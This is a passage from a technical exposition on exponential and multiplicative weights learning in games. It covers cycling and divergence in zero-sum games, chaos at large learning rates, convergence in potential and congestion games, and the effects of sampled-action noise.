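If $\eta$ goes to zero while the players update proportionally more often, the rule turns into a differential equation:

$$\frac{dx_a}{ds} = x_a\Big(u(a)-\sum_b x_b\,u(b)\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where $x_a$ is the share of a population with trait $a$ and grows at a rate equal to the trait's advantage over the average. One unit of time $s$ contains $1/\eta$ rounds, and each round adds about $\eta^2/2$ times the variance to the summed divergence. The increase per unit of time is therefore proportional to $\eta$ and goes to zero as $\eta \to 0$.

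In matching pennies, a constant divergence means that the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes. If play starts at (0.6, 0.5), this product stays at 0.06, so the path is a closed loop on which the probabilities $x$ and $y$ both stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

Paths in larger games need not form closed loops, but Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that in a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, almost every path of this equation returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Because the divergence is constant, the differences between cumulative payoffs stay bounded. The flow also preserves volume in the space of those differences, because the payoffs to a player's actions don't depend on that player's own strategy. Any set of starting points with positive volume must therefore eventually overlap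 one of its earlier positions, since a bounded region can't hold infinitely many non-overlapping sets of the same volume.

When no equilibrium is in the interior, the divergence falls until the actions that no equilibrium uses have died out, and play then cycles among the remaining actions. Play settles only in games whose single equilibrium is in pure strategies.

In the space of cumulative payoffs, the equation's continuous path follows a closed convex curve. The discrete rule moves straight along the tangent for a whole round, which takes it outside the curve. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) describe the standard rule this way in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, and show that the correction in the optimistic variant turns the outward drift into an inward one. A smaller $\eta$ slows the outward drift but doesn't remove it. Cheung points out that this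 surprises people who expect a fine enough approximation to behave like the original.

### Towards the boundary, but to no point on it

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the distance from equilibrium, which grows every round, has no upper bound, so play moves to the boundary. For any small $\delta$ and any interior start other than an equilibrium, there is a round after which at least one action always has probability below $\delta$. Cheung proved the same result independently.

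Cheung's proof is by contradiction. If the divergence stayed below some bound, play would stay in a closed region that excludes the boundary and the equilibria. The payoff variance has a positive minimum in such a region, so the divergence would rise by at least a fixed amount each round and exceed the bound after finitely many rounds.

Bailey and Piliouras also covered games without an interior equilibrium. In these games, play converges to the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria, and within that face it moves away from them as before. If the only equilibrium is a single pair of actions, the face is a point and play converges to it. The divergence result therefore concerns games in which equilibrium requires mixing.

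Play can come arbitrarily close to the boundary without settling there. Cheung showed this for two-player games whose only equilibrium is interior, provided that the learning rates are below $\theta/7$, where $\theta$ is the smallest change in the game's value from deleting one action. In matching pennies $\theta=1$, since a row player who can't show tails loses every round, so the condition is $\eta<1/7$. At least two action probabilities then fall below any given positive level infinitely often and rise back above $\theta/7$ infinitely often. This follows from the regret bound. If an action's probability stayed near zero permanently, the players would in effect be playing the game without that action, and the average payoff would be close to the value of that smaller game. But low regret keeps the average payoff close to the value of the full game. The two values differ by at least $\theta$,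 so for small $\eta$ the average payoff can't be close to both.

The stretches near the corners also get longer. In matching pennies at $\eta=0.5$, a log-ratio can move by at most 1 per round, so an action whose probability has fallen to one in a million needs at least fourteen rounds to get back to 1/2. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, found that in zero-sum games that meet a mild regularity condition, with small enough learning rates, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it from which both players eventually put nearly all their probability on one action each at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, this includes starting points arbitrarily close to the even mix.

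### Nearby starts drift apart

The continuous flow preserves volume and the discrete rule does not. In matching pennies, take a small patch of starting points in the plane whose axes are the two players' log-ratios. One round multiplies its area by

$$1+16\,\eta^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y).$$

At the equilibrium with $\eta=0.5$, this factor is 1.25, so distances grow by about 12% per round ($\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$) and double in about six rounds. With $\eta=0.1$, doubling takes about 139 rounds.

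Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved more generally that small steps make volume in payoff space grow exponentially in every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, where the payoff is one number depending on the row plus another depending on the column. They conclude that the gap between two nearby starting points doubles within a time of order $1/\eta^2$, and call the dynamics chaotic in this sense. An observer who knows the players' cumulative payoffs only approximately therefore cannot predict them accurately for long.

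The theorem has limited implications for play. It applies only while every probability stays above some fixed $\delta$. In a game with an interior equilibrium, play eventually leaves every such region for good, so the theorem covers only the time before that. According to the 2020 paper, expansion in payoff space need not make strategies unstable near the boundary. Log-ratios of 20 and 40, for example, are far apart, but both mean that a player chooses one action with near-certainty. The theorem also requires tiny learning rates, at most 1/512 with two actions per player.

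Volume growth gives a second argument that play approaches the boundary. Each cumulative payoff can change only by a bounded amount per round, so after $t$ rounds a patch of starting points must still fit in a box whose volume grows like a power of $t$. If the whole patch stayed in the inner region, its volume would grow exponentially and soon exceed the box's, so play from some starting point in the patch must leave the region before then. Unlike the divergence argument, this one doesn't need an interior equilibrium, and it gives an explicit time limit. However, it applies only to some starting points in every patch.

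### Shrinking the learning rate doesn't help

In the 2019 paper, Cheung and Piliouras showed that the volume argument still works with the classical remedy, a learning rate that falls like $1/\sqrt t$. The argument only requires the sum of the squared rates to outgrow a multiple of $\ln t$. If the rate is $c/\sqrt t$ with $c$ large enough, every patch still contains starting points from which some probability eventually drops below $\delta$. How large $c$ must be depends on the game and on $\delta$.

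The divergence argument extends to learning rates that change over time if the interior equilibrium is unique and both players use the same schedule $\eta_t$, weighting each round's payoffs by that round's rate. The first-order terms still cancel, and round $t$ adds about $\eta_t^2/2$ times the payoff variance to the summed divergence. If the divergence stayed bounded, the variance would stay above some positive number, and the total increase would be at least a positive multiple of $\sum\eta_t^2$. For $\eta_t=c/\sqrt t$ that sum is infinite, so the divergence cannot stay bounded, and play goes to the boundary from every starting point except the equilibrium.

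Play moves away from equilibrium slowly when the learning rate is $0.5/\sqrt t$. The squares of the learning rates over a million rounds add up to about 3.6, about the same as for fourteen rounds at a constant 0.5. After a million rounds, play from (0.6, 0.5) would therefore be roughly as far from equilibrium as in the last row of the table.

If the learning rate falls like $1/t$, its squares have a finite sum, so the total increase in divergence is also finite and play may never reach the boundary. But the divergence still never decreases, so the players cannot reach the equilibrium under any common schedule unless they start there.

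## When does play settle if players react to each other's exact strategies?

In zero-sum games, the players' reactions carry them away from an interior equilibrium, but in many other games their interests partly agree. The clearest case is a potential game, in which a single function Φ of the players' actions changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. The coordination game is a potential game, with the common payoff as Φ. Matching pennies is not. If the loser switches each time, play cycles through all four action pairs, and each switch raises that player's payoff by 2. Φ would then have to rise by 8 over a cycle that returns to its starting point, which is impossible.

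The standard examples are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and pays for each one a cost that depends on how many players use it. If $c_e(j)$ is the cost of road $e$ with $j$ users, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_e \sum_{j=1}^{\text{users of } e} c_e(j).$$

When a driver changes roads, the old road's sum loses its last term and the new road's sum gains a term. The added term minus the removed term is the change in that driver's own cost. Here the players want to lower Φ, because it is a sum of costs.

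In a potential game, all players push the potential Φ in the same direction. But they update simultaneously, each reacting to the others' previous strategies, so whether play settles depends on how much they change their strategies in one round.

### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two drivers each choose road A or road B, and each earns 1 if they choose different roads and 0 if they choose the same one. This anti-coordination game has two strict equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A), and a mixed one in which both drivers use each road half the time.

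If both drivers start with the same probability $x$ of taking A, their probabilities stay equal, so $x$ alone describes play. A driver expects to earn $1-x$ on road A and $x$ on road B, so each driver's log-ratio $u$ changes by $\eta(1-2x)$ per round. Near the even mix this change is about $-\eta u/2$, so each round multiplies $u$ by about $1-\eta/2$. At $\eta=3$ the factor is $-1/2$, and each round moves the drivers to the other side of the even mix, half as far from it. At $\eta=5$ the factor is $-3/2$, and they land further away than they started. The boundary between the two cases is $\eta=4$, where the factor is $-1$.

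The table shows the probabilities of road A for identical drivers at both rates, and for two drivers at $\eta=5$ who start slightly apart.

| Round | η = 3, both drivers | η = 5, both drivers | η = 5, first driver | η = 5, second driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.700 | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.240 | 0.132 | 0.387 |
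| 4 | 0.506 | 0.810 | 0.320 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.161 | 0.005 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 0.502 | 0.851 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At $\eta=5$, the identical drivers end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.855 and 0.145 of taking a given road. They are on the same road about three quarters of the time, so each earns about 0.25 a round, compared with 0.5 at the mixed equilibrium. Yet each driver's average strategy is 1/2, exactly the mixed equilibrium.

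The guarantee about joint play doesn't help here either. A driver who used the same road in every round would have earned 1/2 on average, so each driver has a regret of about 0.25 per round and the joint play is far from any coarse correlated equilibrium. This is consistent with the regret bound, since $\eta/8$ is 0.625 at this learning rate.

Palaiopanos and colleagues found this cycle in a game where a road costs half the number of drivers on it. Payoff differences there are half as large as in the table, so their $\eta=10$ corresponds to $\eta=5$ here. They proved that almost every identical start leads to the cycle, except those from which the drivers land exactly on the even mix.

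The linear variant, which multiplies the probability of a road with cost $c$ by $1-\varepsilon c$, behaves very differently at the same setting, $\varepsilon = 1-e^{-10}$, which is almost 1. If the drivers are identical and each takes road A with probability $x$, road A costs $(1+x)/2$ and road B costs $(2-x)/2$, so the factors are almost exactly $(1-x)/2$ and $x/2$. Multiplying the old probabilities $x$ and $1-x$ by these factors gives equal weights, so the drivers reach the even mix in one round, up to a tiny error.

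Palaiopanos and colleagues' main theorem is that, in every congestion game, the linear variant lowers the expected potential in every round unless play is at a fixed point. Each player may use a different constant rate, provided the factors $1-\varepsilon c$ stay positive. The proof uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967. It concerns polynomials with no negative coefficients whose variables are the probabilities in several distributions. If each probability is multiplied by the polynomial's derivative with respect to it, and each distribution is then rescaled to sum to one, the polynomial rises unless the probabilities are unchanged. The proof applies this inequality to a polynomial that equals a constant minus the expected potential and for which this step is the linear update.

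If the fixed points are isolated and play starts in the interior, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that play converged to a point where some unused action would do better than the player's strategy. From some round on, that action would gain probability every round, so its probability could not go to zero. The theorem also holds if only some players update in a given round, whichever ones they are.

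### From cycles to chaos

When the roads differ, play under the exponential rule can fail to settle even into a cycle. In the second example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, the costs of the two roads are 0.25 and 0.35 times the number of drivers on each, and $\eta=40$. At the mixed equilibrium, both drivers take the cheaper road with probability 0.75. The researchers use a theorem by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke about applying a continuous function of one variable repeatedly. If some starting value falls on each of the first two applications and the third brings it back to where it started or higher, the function has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting values that never settle into any cycle.

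In this game, a driver's log-ratio changes by $18-24x$ per round, where $x$ is the probability of choosing the cheaper road. If identical drivers start at $x=0.9997$, the probability moves to 0.893, then 0.213, then 0.99999.

The learning rate in this example is very large, but with larger payoffs a small rate would be just as disruptive. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies a continuous flow of traffic over two roads whose travel times rise linearly with use. The model has the same one-variable form as two identical drivers. More traffic widens the differences in travel time, which has the same effect as increasing $\eta$, so any fixed rate becomes too large once demand is high enough. If the equilibrium splits traffic evenly, high demand leads only to an attracting two-round cycle. For other splits, high enough demand leads to Li–Yorke chaos. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader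 Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the finding to a family of related learning rules.

In all the non-convergent examples of Palaiopanos and colleagues, both players start at the same strategy, and they left open whether play can also fail to converge from other starts. The last two columns of the table suggest that with two drivers it can't. A difference of 0.01 at the start is enough to put the drivers on different roads within six rounds, and each then earns 1 per round.

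### All symmetric games with two actions

Wang and colleagues settled this for every symmetric two-player game with two actions. In a symmetric game the players have the same actions and would have the same payoffs if they swapped places. Two numbers determine the dynamics. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be how much more A pays than B when the opponent plays A, and $\varepsilon_2$ how much more A pays than B when the opponent plays B. Writing $r_i$ for player $i$'s ratio of A's probability to B's, the update becomes

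$$r_1^{t+1} = r_1^t\, e^{\eta f(r_2^t)}, \qquad r_2^{t+1} = r_2^t\, e^{\eta f(r_1^t)}, \qquad f(r)=\frac{\varepsilon_1 r+\varepsilon_2}{1+r}.$$

Here $f(r)$ is the expected advantage of A against an opponent with ratio $r$. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have opposite signs, this advantage is zero when the opponent plays A with probability $q = |\varepsilon_2|/(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|)$, and in the mixed equilibrium both players play A with probability $q$. The outcome depends on the signs of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ and on which side of $q$ the players start.

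| Signs | Start | Where play goes | Condition on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ > 0, ε₂ > 0 | any | both A | none |
| ε₁ < 0, ε₂ < 0 | any | both B | none |
| ε₁ > 0, ε₂ < 0 | both above q | both A | none |
| ε₁ > 0, ε₂ < 0 | both below q | both B | none |
| ε₁ > 0, ε₂ < 0 | on opposite sides of q | both A, both B or the mixed equilibrium | η < 8/(\|ε₁\|+\|ε₂\|) |
| ε₁ < 0, ε₂ > 0 | different probabilities | the player who starts with more A plays A, the other B | none |
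| ε₁ < 0, ε₂ > 0 | identical | the mixed equilibrium | η < 8/(\|ε₁\|+\|ε₂\|) |
| ε₁ = 0, ε₂ < 0 | any | both B | none |
| ε₁ = 0, ε₂ > 0 | identical | both A | none |
| ε₁ = 0, ε₂ > 0 | different probabilities | at least one player plays A for certain; the other may keep mixing | none |

The table covers only interior starting points where neither player is exactly at $q$. If both players start at $q$, play never moves, and if only one does, neither is at $q$ after one round.

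When $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have the same sign, one action is better whatever the opponent does, and the probability of playing the other falls to zero exponentially fast. In the coordination game, where $\varepsilon_1=1$ and $\varepsilon_2=-1$, play also converges exponentially fast if both players initially favor the same action.

The hardest case is anti-coordination with both players on the same side of $q$. If both use A too often, both shift away from A and may jump over $q$ together, as the drivers do in rounds 0 to 3 of the table. Wang and colleagues track the gap between the two log-ratios. The player who uses A more faces the opponent who uses it less and has the stronger reason to play A, so the gap can only grow. For the two drivers who start at 0.60 and 0.61, the gap grows from 0.042 to 0.142, 0.464, 1.42 and 3.97 in the first four rounds.

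The players can jump over $q$ together only from nearby, because one round moves a log-ratio by at most $\eta$ times the larger of $|\varepsilon_1|$ and $|\varepsilon_2|$. Each joint jump widens the gap by at least a fixed factor, so only finitely many can happen before the gap is too wide. After that, the players can't stay on the same side forever, because their ratios would move steadily towards the cutoff and meet there, closing the gap. So at some point one player is above $q$ and the other below it, and from then on they move apart exponentially fast. This argument works for every constant $\eta$, so it rules out cycles and chaos in two-driver games like those of Palaiopanos and colleagues unless the drivers start out identical.

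If the players start with identical strategies, convergence requires the condition on $\eta$. Each round multiplies the distance from the mixed equilibrium, measured as a log-ratio, by a factor between $1-\eta(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|)/4$ and 1. The lower end is above −1 exactly when $\eta < 8/(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|)$, and the distance then shrinks to zero. In the drivers' game, $|\varepsilon_1|=|\varepsilon_2|=1$, so the threshold for $\eta$ is 4, as found above. In the chaotic example, the threshold is $8/0.6\approx 13$, well below the learning rate of 40.

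The bound is sharp when $q=1/2$. For other values of $q$ it is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. Close to the equilibrium the factor is $1-\eta(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|)\,q(1-q)$, so with $q=0.75$, players who start from the same strategy near the mixed equilibrium still converge to it for learning rates up to about $10.7/(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|)$.

The coordination game has the same cycle, because swapping the names of the column player's actions turns it into the anti-coordination game. Players who start at 0.6 and 0.4 with $\eta=5$ end up alternating between 0.855 and 0.145, with one player at 0.855 whenever the other is at 0.145.

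The last row of the table covers the earlier game, in which players incur a loss only when both choose B. Although that game has line segments of equilibria, exponential weights converges to a single point because the ratio of each player's probability of A to that of B only rises. With $\eta=1$ and starting probabilities of A of 0.99 and 0.5, the first player's probability approaches 1 so quickly that the second player's converges to about 0.506.

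These results look very different from the ones for matching pennies, which is not a symmetric game. A symmetric game with two actions always has an equilibrium in which neither player mixes. The geometry differs too. One round multiplies a small area in the plane of log-ratios by

$$1-\eta^2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y),$$

where matching pennies has a plus sign. For small $\eta$ the area therefore shrinks where matching pennies makes it grow.

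Even so, small changes can keep play from reaching the mixed equilibrium. In the anti-coordination game, play converges to it only if both players start with the same strategy, and these starting points form a single line through the square of possible strategy pairs. If players react to sampled actions instead, the random draws soon make even identical players' strategies differ. The harder cases of the theorem also require both players to use the same learning rate, and the theorem gives no speed of convergence for them. Wang and colleagues leave open whether play converges in symmetric games with three or more actions. Their preliminary simulations show convergence in many of these games but not all.

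### Why a small enough rate works in potential games

For potential games of any size, the reason that slow learners make progress together is fairly simple. Suppose that one player moves from $p$ to $p'$ in response to payoffs $u$. The update formula gives

$$\sum_a \big(p'(a)-p(a)\big)u(a) = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p'\|p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\|p')}{\eta} \;\ge\; \frac{\|p'-p\|_1^2}{\eta},$$

where $\|p'-p\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in the player's probabilities. The inequality is a standard one, due to Pinsker. So a player who moves alone always gains, whatever the learning rate.

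When everybody moves at once, the gains add up, but each player has reacted to strategies that the others are just abandoning. The resulting error is at most $L/2$ times the sum of the squared moves, where $L$ measures how quickly payoffs change with strategies. (From here on, players want Φ to be high.) The potential therefore rises by at least

$$\Big(\frac1\eta-\frac L2\Big)\sum_i\|p_i'-p_i\|_1^2.$$

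This is positive whenever a player moves and $\eta<2/L$. In the drivers' game $L=1/2$, so the condition is again $\eta<4$. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules that includes exponential weights. It assumes $\eta\le 1/L$, which makes the bracket at least $1/(2\eta)$. If players take turns, the error term disappears and the potential never falls, whatever the learning rate.

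The potential can't rise forever, so the moves must shrink to zero. If the fixed points are isolated, play then converges to one of them, which must be a Nash equilibrium if play starts in the interior, for the same reason as with the linear variant. Almost all potential games have isolated equilibria. In 2009, Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos showed that in the continuous-time limit, play converges to a pure equilibrium for almost all congestion games and almost all starts.

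A rising potential does not guarantee convergence. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (2026) constructs an infinitely differentiable function on which a relative of exponential weights that uses Euclidean regularization, running in continuous time, climbs forever without approaching a stationary point. The rule reacts to the accumulated gradient, not the current one. Play oscillates so that the current gradient always favors some direction, but the accumulated gradient in that direction stays negative and the rule never moves that way. In finite potential games, the potential is a polynomial, so this rule converges to a single equilibrium.

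### How long it can take

Small changes in strategy don't always mean that play is near an equilibrium. Suppose that $\eta=0.5$ and that, for 100 rounds, action 1 has had a payoff of 1 and action 2 a payoff of 0. A player who began with equal weights now plays action 2 with probability about $e^{-50}$. If the payoffs then swap, the player's strategy is almost as bad as possible, yet it hardly changes for most of the next 100 rounds.

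This inertia separates exponential weights from methods such as gradient descent. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) proves that in potential games, a broad class of mirror descent rules reaches an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Exponential weights is also a mirror descent rule, but the proof only covers rules whose regularizer (the function that penalizes movement) is smooth up to the boundary of the strategy space. Exponential weights uses entropy, which becomes infinitely steep there.

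Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) show that exponential weights cannot achieve such a rate. They construct two-player games with $m$ actions per player, in which both players always receive the same payoff. Play from the uniform start needs at least $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds to approach an equilibrium to within an error that shrinks only like a power of $1/m$. (Ω means "at least a constant times".)

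The good payoffs lie on a spiral path through the payoff matrix, and each is 1 higher than the last. At every stage one player can gain by moving to the next cell, and the players cannot skip cells. But the action needed for the next step has been earning much less than the others. Roughly, if the players have spent 1,000 rounds at a payoff of 10, an unused action that earned 0 throughout is 10,000 behind in total payoff. If its payoff is now 11 against 10, it gains 1 per round and needs 10,000 rounds to catch up. The next stage takes longer still, and the waiting times grow like a factorial.

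Raising $\eta$ doesn't help, because in the log-ratio formula it multiplies both the old deficit and the new gains. The lower bound also holds for learning rates that fall like $1/t^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$. For fictitious play, the limit of an infinitely large learning rate, the same researchers found games with $n$ players and two actions each in which the time is doubly exponential in $n$.

A loosely matching upper bound holds when the players take turns and each changes strategy only if doing so gains at least $\epsilon$. Every no-regret rule then reaches a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\epsilon^2))$ rounds, though this bound is extremely large even for moderate accuracy.

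### Telling in advance where play will go

Convergence theorems for potential games don't identify which equilibrium play reaches from a given start, and they don't cover games without a potential. In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Hirota (2026) gives a convergence test that depends only on the payoffs and the starting strategies and applies to any two-player game with a strict equilibrium.

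Call the equilibrium actions the targets. Let $X$ be the smallest log-ratio between the row player's target and any of the player's other actions, and let $Y$ be the same for the column player. The more the column player favours the target, the better the row player's target does. So for each value of $Y$ one can compute a lower bound $F(Y)$ on the speed at which $X$ grows, and likewise a lower bound $G(X)$ for $Y$. Let $X_0$ and $Y_0$ be the levels above which these bounds are positive. In its basic form the test is whether

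$$E=\int_{X_0}^{X}|G(s)|\,ds+\int_{Y_0}^{Y}|F(s)|\,ds$$

is greater than zero. If it is, play converges to the target equilibrium.

An integral is negative when its player starts below the threshold, but the other player can make up for this by starting far enough above it. While one player is still below the threshold, $X$ and $Y$ move in opposite directions in the worst case, and the changes in the two integrals then cancel. $E$ therefore never falls, and the lagging player eventually passes the threshold. In the coordination game, $E$ is positive for both-A exactly when the two probabilities of A add up to more than 1, so starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 lead to both-A. The test is exact in this way for every coordination game with two actions.

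Hirota proves the theorem for the continuous-time equation and then extends it to exponential weights, with explicit conditions on $\eta$ that hold whenever $\eta$ is small enough. One of his examples adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors. Both players get 2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. The game has no potential, and from some starts play goes to the mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors rather than to the new action. If the row player starts with probability 0.1 on the new action and the column player with 0.964, the column player's new action at first earns less than each of the other three, so its probability falls. Even so, $E\approx1.18$ and play ends with both players on the new action. The proof covers $\eta$ up to about 0.06, and in Hirota's numerical runs $E$ never fell for rates up to 0.5.

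The test identifies a smaller share of the starts that converge as the number of actions grows. Hirota drew 100 random games for each size from two to six actions per player, and simulated 2,000 starts in each game. With two actions, 92.3% of starts converged to the chosen equilibrium and the test identified all of them. With three actions, 83.2% converged and the test identified 47.5%. With six, 56.9% converged and the test identified 0.1%. Using sixteen adjusted versions of the test together raised detection to 55.4% with three actions and 0.7% with six. Every path that converges eventually passes the test, so an observer can also apply it during learning. With four to six actions, paths passed the basic version after about 70% of the time they took to enter a simpler safe region around the equilibrium, and the adjusted versions after about 40%.

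## What changes when players react to the actions actually drawn?

The convergence results for potential games assume that each player knows the others' exact probabilities. Players who see only the actions the others drew get a noisy version of this information, and the path of play becomes random. D'Andrea and colleagues study this case for finite games with any number of players, who draw their actions independently of one another in each round.

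### A Markov chain of strategies

A Markov chain is a random sequence whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The profile of mixed strategies $p^t$ is a Markov chain, because the update is

$$p_i^{t+1}(a)=\frac{p_i^t(a)\,e^{\eta_i u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)}}{\sum_b p_i^t(b)\,e^{\eta_i u_i(b,a_{-i}^t)}}.$$

The strategies $p^t$ determine the probabilities of the draws $a^t$, and $p^t$ and $a^t$ together determine $p^{t+1}$. Earlier rounds affect later play only through $p^t$.

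Some related rules, such as gradient descent, lack this property. Bailey and colleagues point out that under gradient descent, many different payoff records lead to the same strategy on the boundary. A player who shows heads with certainty may go back to mixing after one bad round or only after a hundred, and the current strategy isn't enough to tell which. Under exponential weights, a larger payoff lead for an action always gives it a higher probability, so the strategy contains everything about the record that matters.

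Because the learning rate is constant, the rule for moving from one state to the next is also the same in every round. With a rate of $1/\sqrt t$, the log-ratios would move ten times less in round 10,000 than in round 100, so predicting the next step would require knowing the round number as well as the strategies. With a constant rate, whenever play returns to an earlier profile, every future event has the same chance as on the first visit. So if an event has at least a 1% chance of happening from every profile in a region, and play keeps returning to that region, the event eventually happens with probability one.

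In the coordination game, let the row player use A with probability $x$ and the column player with probability $y$, and let both use the rate $\eta$. Each player's log-ratio goes up by $\eta$ if the opponent draws A and down by $\eta$ if the opponent draws B. The new probabilities are therefore

$$x^+=\frac{x e^{\eta}}{x e^{\eta}+1-x}\quad\text{or}\quad x^-=\frac{x}{x+(1-x)e^{\eta}},$$

and likewise for $y$. Four transitions are possible. The last two columns give the numbers for $\eta=0.1$ when play is at (0.6, 0.7).

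| Row draws, column draws | Probability | New state | Probability from (0.6, 0.7) | New state from (0.6, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | $xy$ | $(x^+,y^+)$ | 0.42 | (0.624, 0.721) |
| A, B | $x(1-y)$ | $(x^-,y^+)$ | 0.18 | (0.576, 0.721) |
| B, A | $(1-x)y$ | $(x^+,y^-)$ | 0.28 | (0.624, 0.679) |
| B, B | $(1-x)(1-y)$ | $(x^-,y^-)$ | 0.12 | (0.576, 0.679) |

D'Andrea and colleagues prove that play in this game ends at both-A or both-B with probability one. Let $f(x,y)$ be the probability that it ends at both-A. Because the transition rule never changes, $f$ at any state is the average of $f$ at the four possible next states, weighted by the probabilities in the table. This equation, the values of $f$ at the corners, and continuity away from the corners (A, B) and (B, A) together determine $f$, but D'Andrea and colleagues doubt that an explicit formula exists.

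They instead estimated $f$ by simulating 500 runs from each point on a grid of starts, with $\eta=0.1$. From (0.6, 0.7), 93% of the runs ended at both-A, and from (0.3, 0.8), 75% did. Players who react to exact probabilities always end at both-A from either start.

### What stays the same on average

Over a single round, sampling leaves the average change in log-ratios and cumulative payoffs the same as under exact feedback. The probabilities themselves behave differently, because a probability is an S-shaped function of the log-ratio. Above 1/2 the curve flattens, so a step up gains less probability than an equal step down loses. From (0.6, 0.7) at $\eta=0.1$, exact feedback takes $x$ to 0.60956, while the average over the possible draws is 0.60935. The gap is about

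$$2\eta^2\,x(1-x)(2x-1)\,y(1-y),$$

which is half the variance of the log-ratio's change times the curvature of the S-curve. Sampling therefore pulls the average probability towards 1/2 from both sides. From the second round on, the average cumulative payoffs differ too, because the payoffs that a player can expect in round 2 depend on the probabilities that round 1 produced.

A gap of 0.0002, though small, breaks the simplest proof that play converges. With exact feedback and small enough rates, the potential of a potential game rises in every round. With sampled actions, the proof would need the potential to rise on average, but D'Andrea and colleagues show that it can fall on average even in the coordination game, where the players' common expected payoff $xy+(1-x)(1-y)$ serves as the potential. Suppose that $x=0.493$ and $y=0.25$, that the column player uses $\eta=0.1$, and that the row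 player's rate is so small that $x$ hardly moves. The row player leans slightly towards B, so both would gain if the column player leaned further towards B, and the column player's log-ratio does fall on average. But the curvature raises the average of $y$ by more than this fall lowers it, and the expected payoff drops by about three millionths.

For any set of action profiles, the difference between the share of rounds in which players draw a profile from the set and the average probability of doing so still goes to zero almost surely. An event happens only finitely often if its probabilities over all rounds have a finite sum, and infinitely often if the sum is infinite.

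How much the noise matters depends on the time scale. Over $s/\eta$ rounds with $s$ fixed, each round adds noise of order $\eta$ to the log-ratios. These shocks behave much like independent ones and mostly cancel, so their total is of order $\sqrt{s\eta}$. Players with small learning rates therefore stay close to the deterministic path for a while. Hirota uses this to extend his convergence test to sampled actions. In 4,000 simulated runs at each learning rate, all from the same start and limited to $60/\eta$ rounds, play got close to the target equilibrium in 94.5% of runs at $\eta=1$, 98.3% at 0.5, 99.9% at 0.2, and all runs at 0.1 or below.

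Without a time limit, the noise keeps accumulating however small $\eta$ is. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies a continuous-time version in which random shocks hit the players' payoffs. Cumulative payoffs drift as they would without noise, but the strategies gain an extra term, which for exponential weights with two actions is the same pull towards 1/2. The paper's main finding is that "uncertainty favors extremes", meaning that in any game and at any level of noise, every player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. This is compatible with the pull towards 1/2, which concerns the average over many runs. In each single run, the log-ratio wanders ever further from zero, and when it is far from zero in either direction, the player chooses one of the two actions almost every time.

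### Where play can go

A rest point is a profile that play never leaves. Every pure profile is a rest point. Each player puts all weight on one action, and the other actions stay at weight zero because the update only multiplies weights. This includes (A, B) in the coordination game, where both players earn 0 and either would gain by switching.

The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is a rest point under exact feedback but not when players sample. At $\eta=0.1$, the first draws move each player's probability of playing a given action from 0.5 to either 0.525 or 0.475. In general, a mixed profile is a rest point of the chain only if, for each player, all the actions that player uses earn the same payoff against every action profile the others might draw.

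Multiplication by zero also keeps play on any face of the boundary, which is the set of profiles that give certain actions probability zero. If the column player of the coordination game is certain to play A, play stays on that edge of the square, and the row player's log-ratio rises by $\eta$ every round, with no randomness.

An action that starts with positive probability always has positive probability, so play that starts in the interior never reaches the boundary in finite time. At $\eta=0.1$, a player of the coordination game needs at least 139 rounds to reduce an action's probability from 1/2 to one in a million. When play converges to a corner, the players may still stop drawing any other actions after finitely many rounds.

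### Why there is no single stationary distribution

A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over states that stays the same after one more round. For many Markov chains, standard theorems guarantee that exactly one exists and that it describes the long run from any starting state. *An ergodic theorem for iterated maps* (Elton, 1987) covers processes much like this one, in which each step applies a map drawn at random from a finite set, with probabilities that may depend on the current position. If the maps bring any two points closer together on average, the stationary distribution is unique, and long-run averages converge to the same constant from every starting point.

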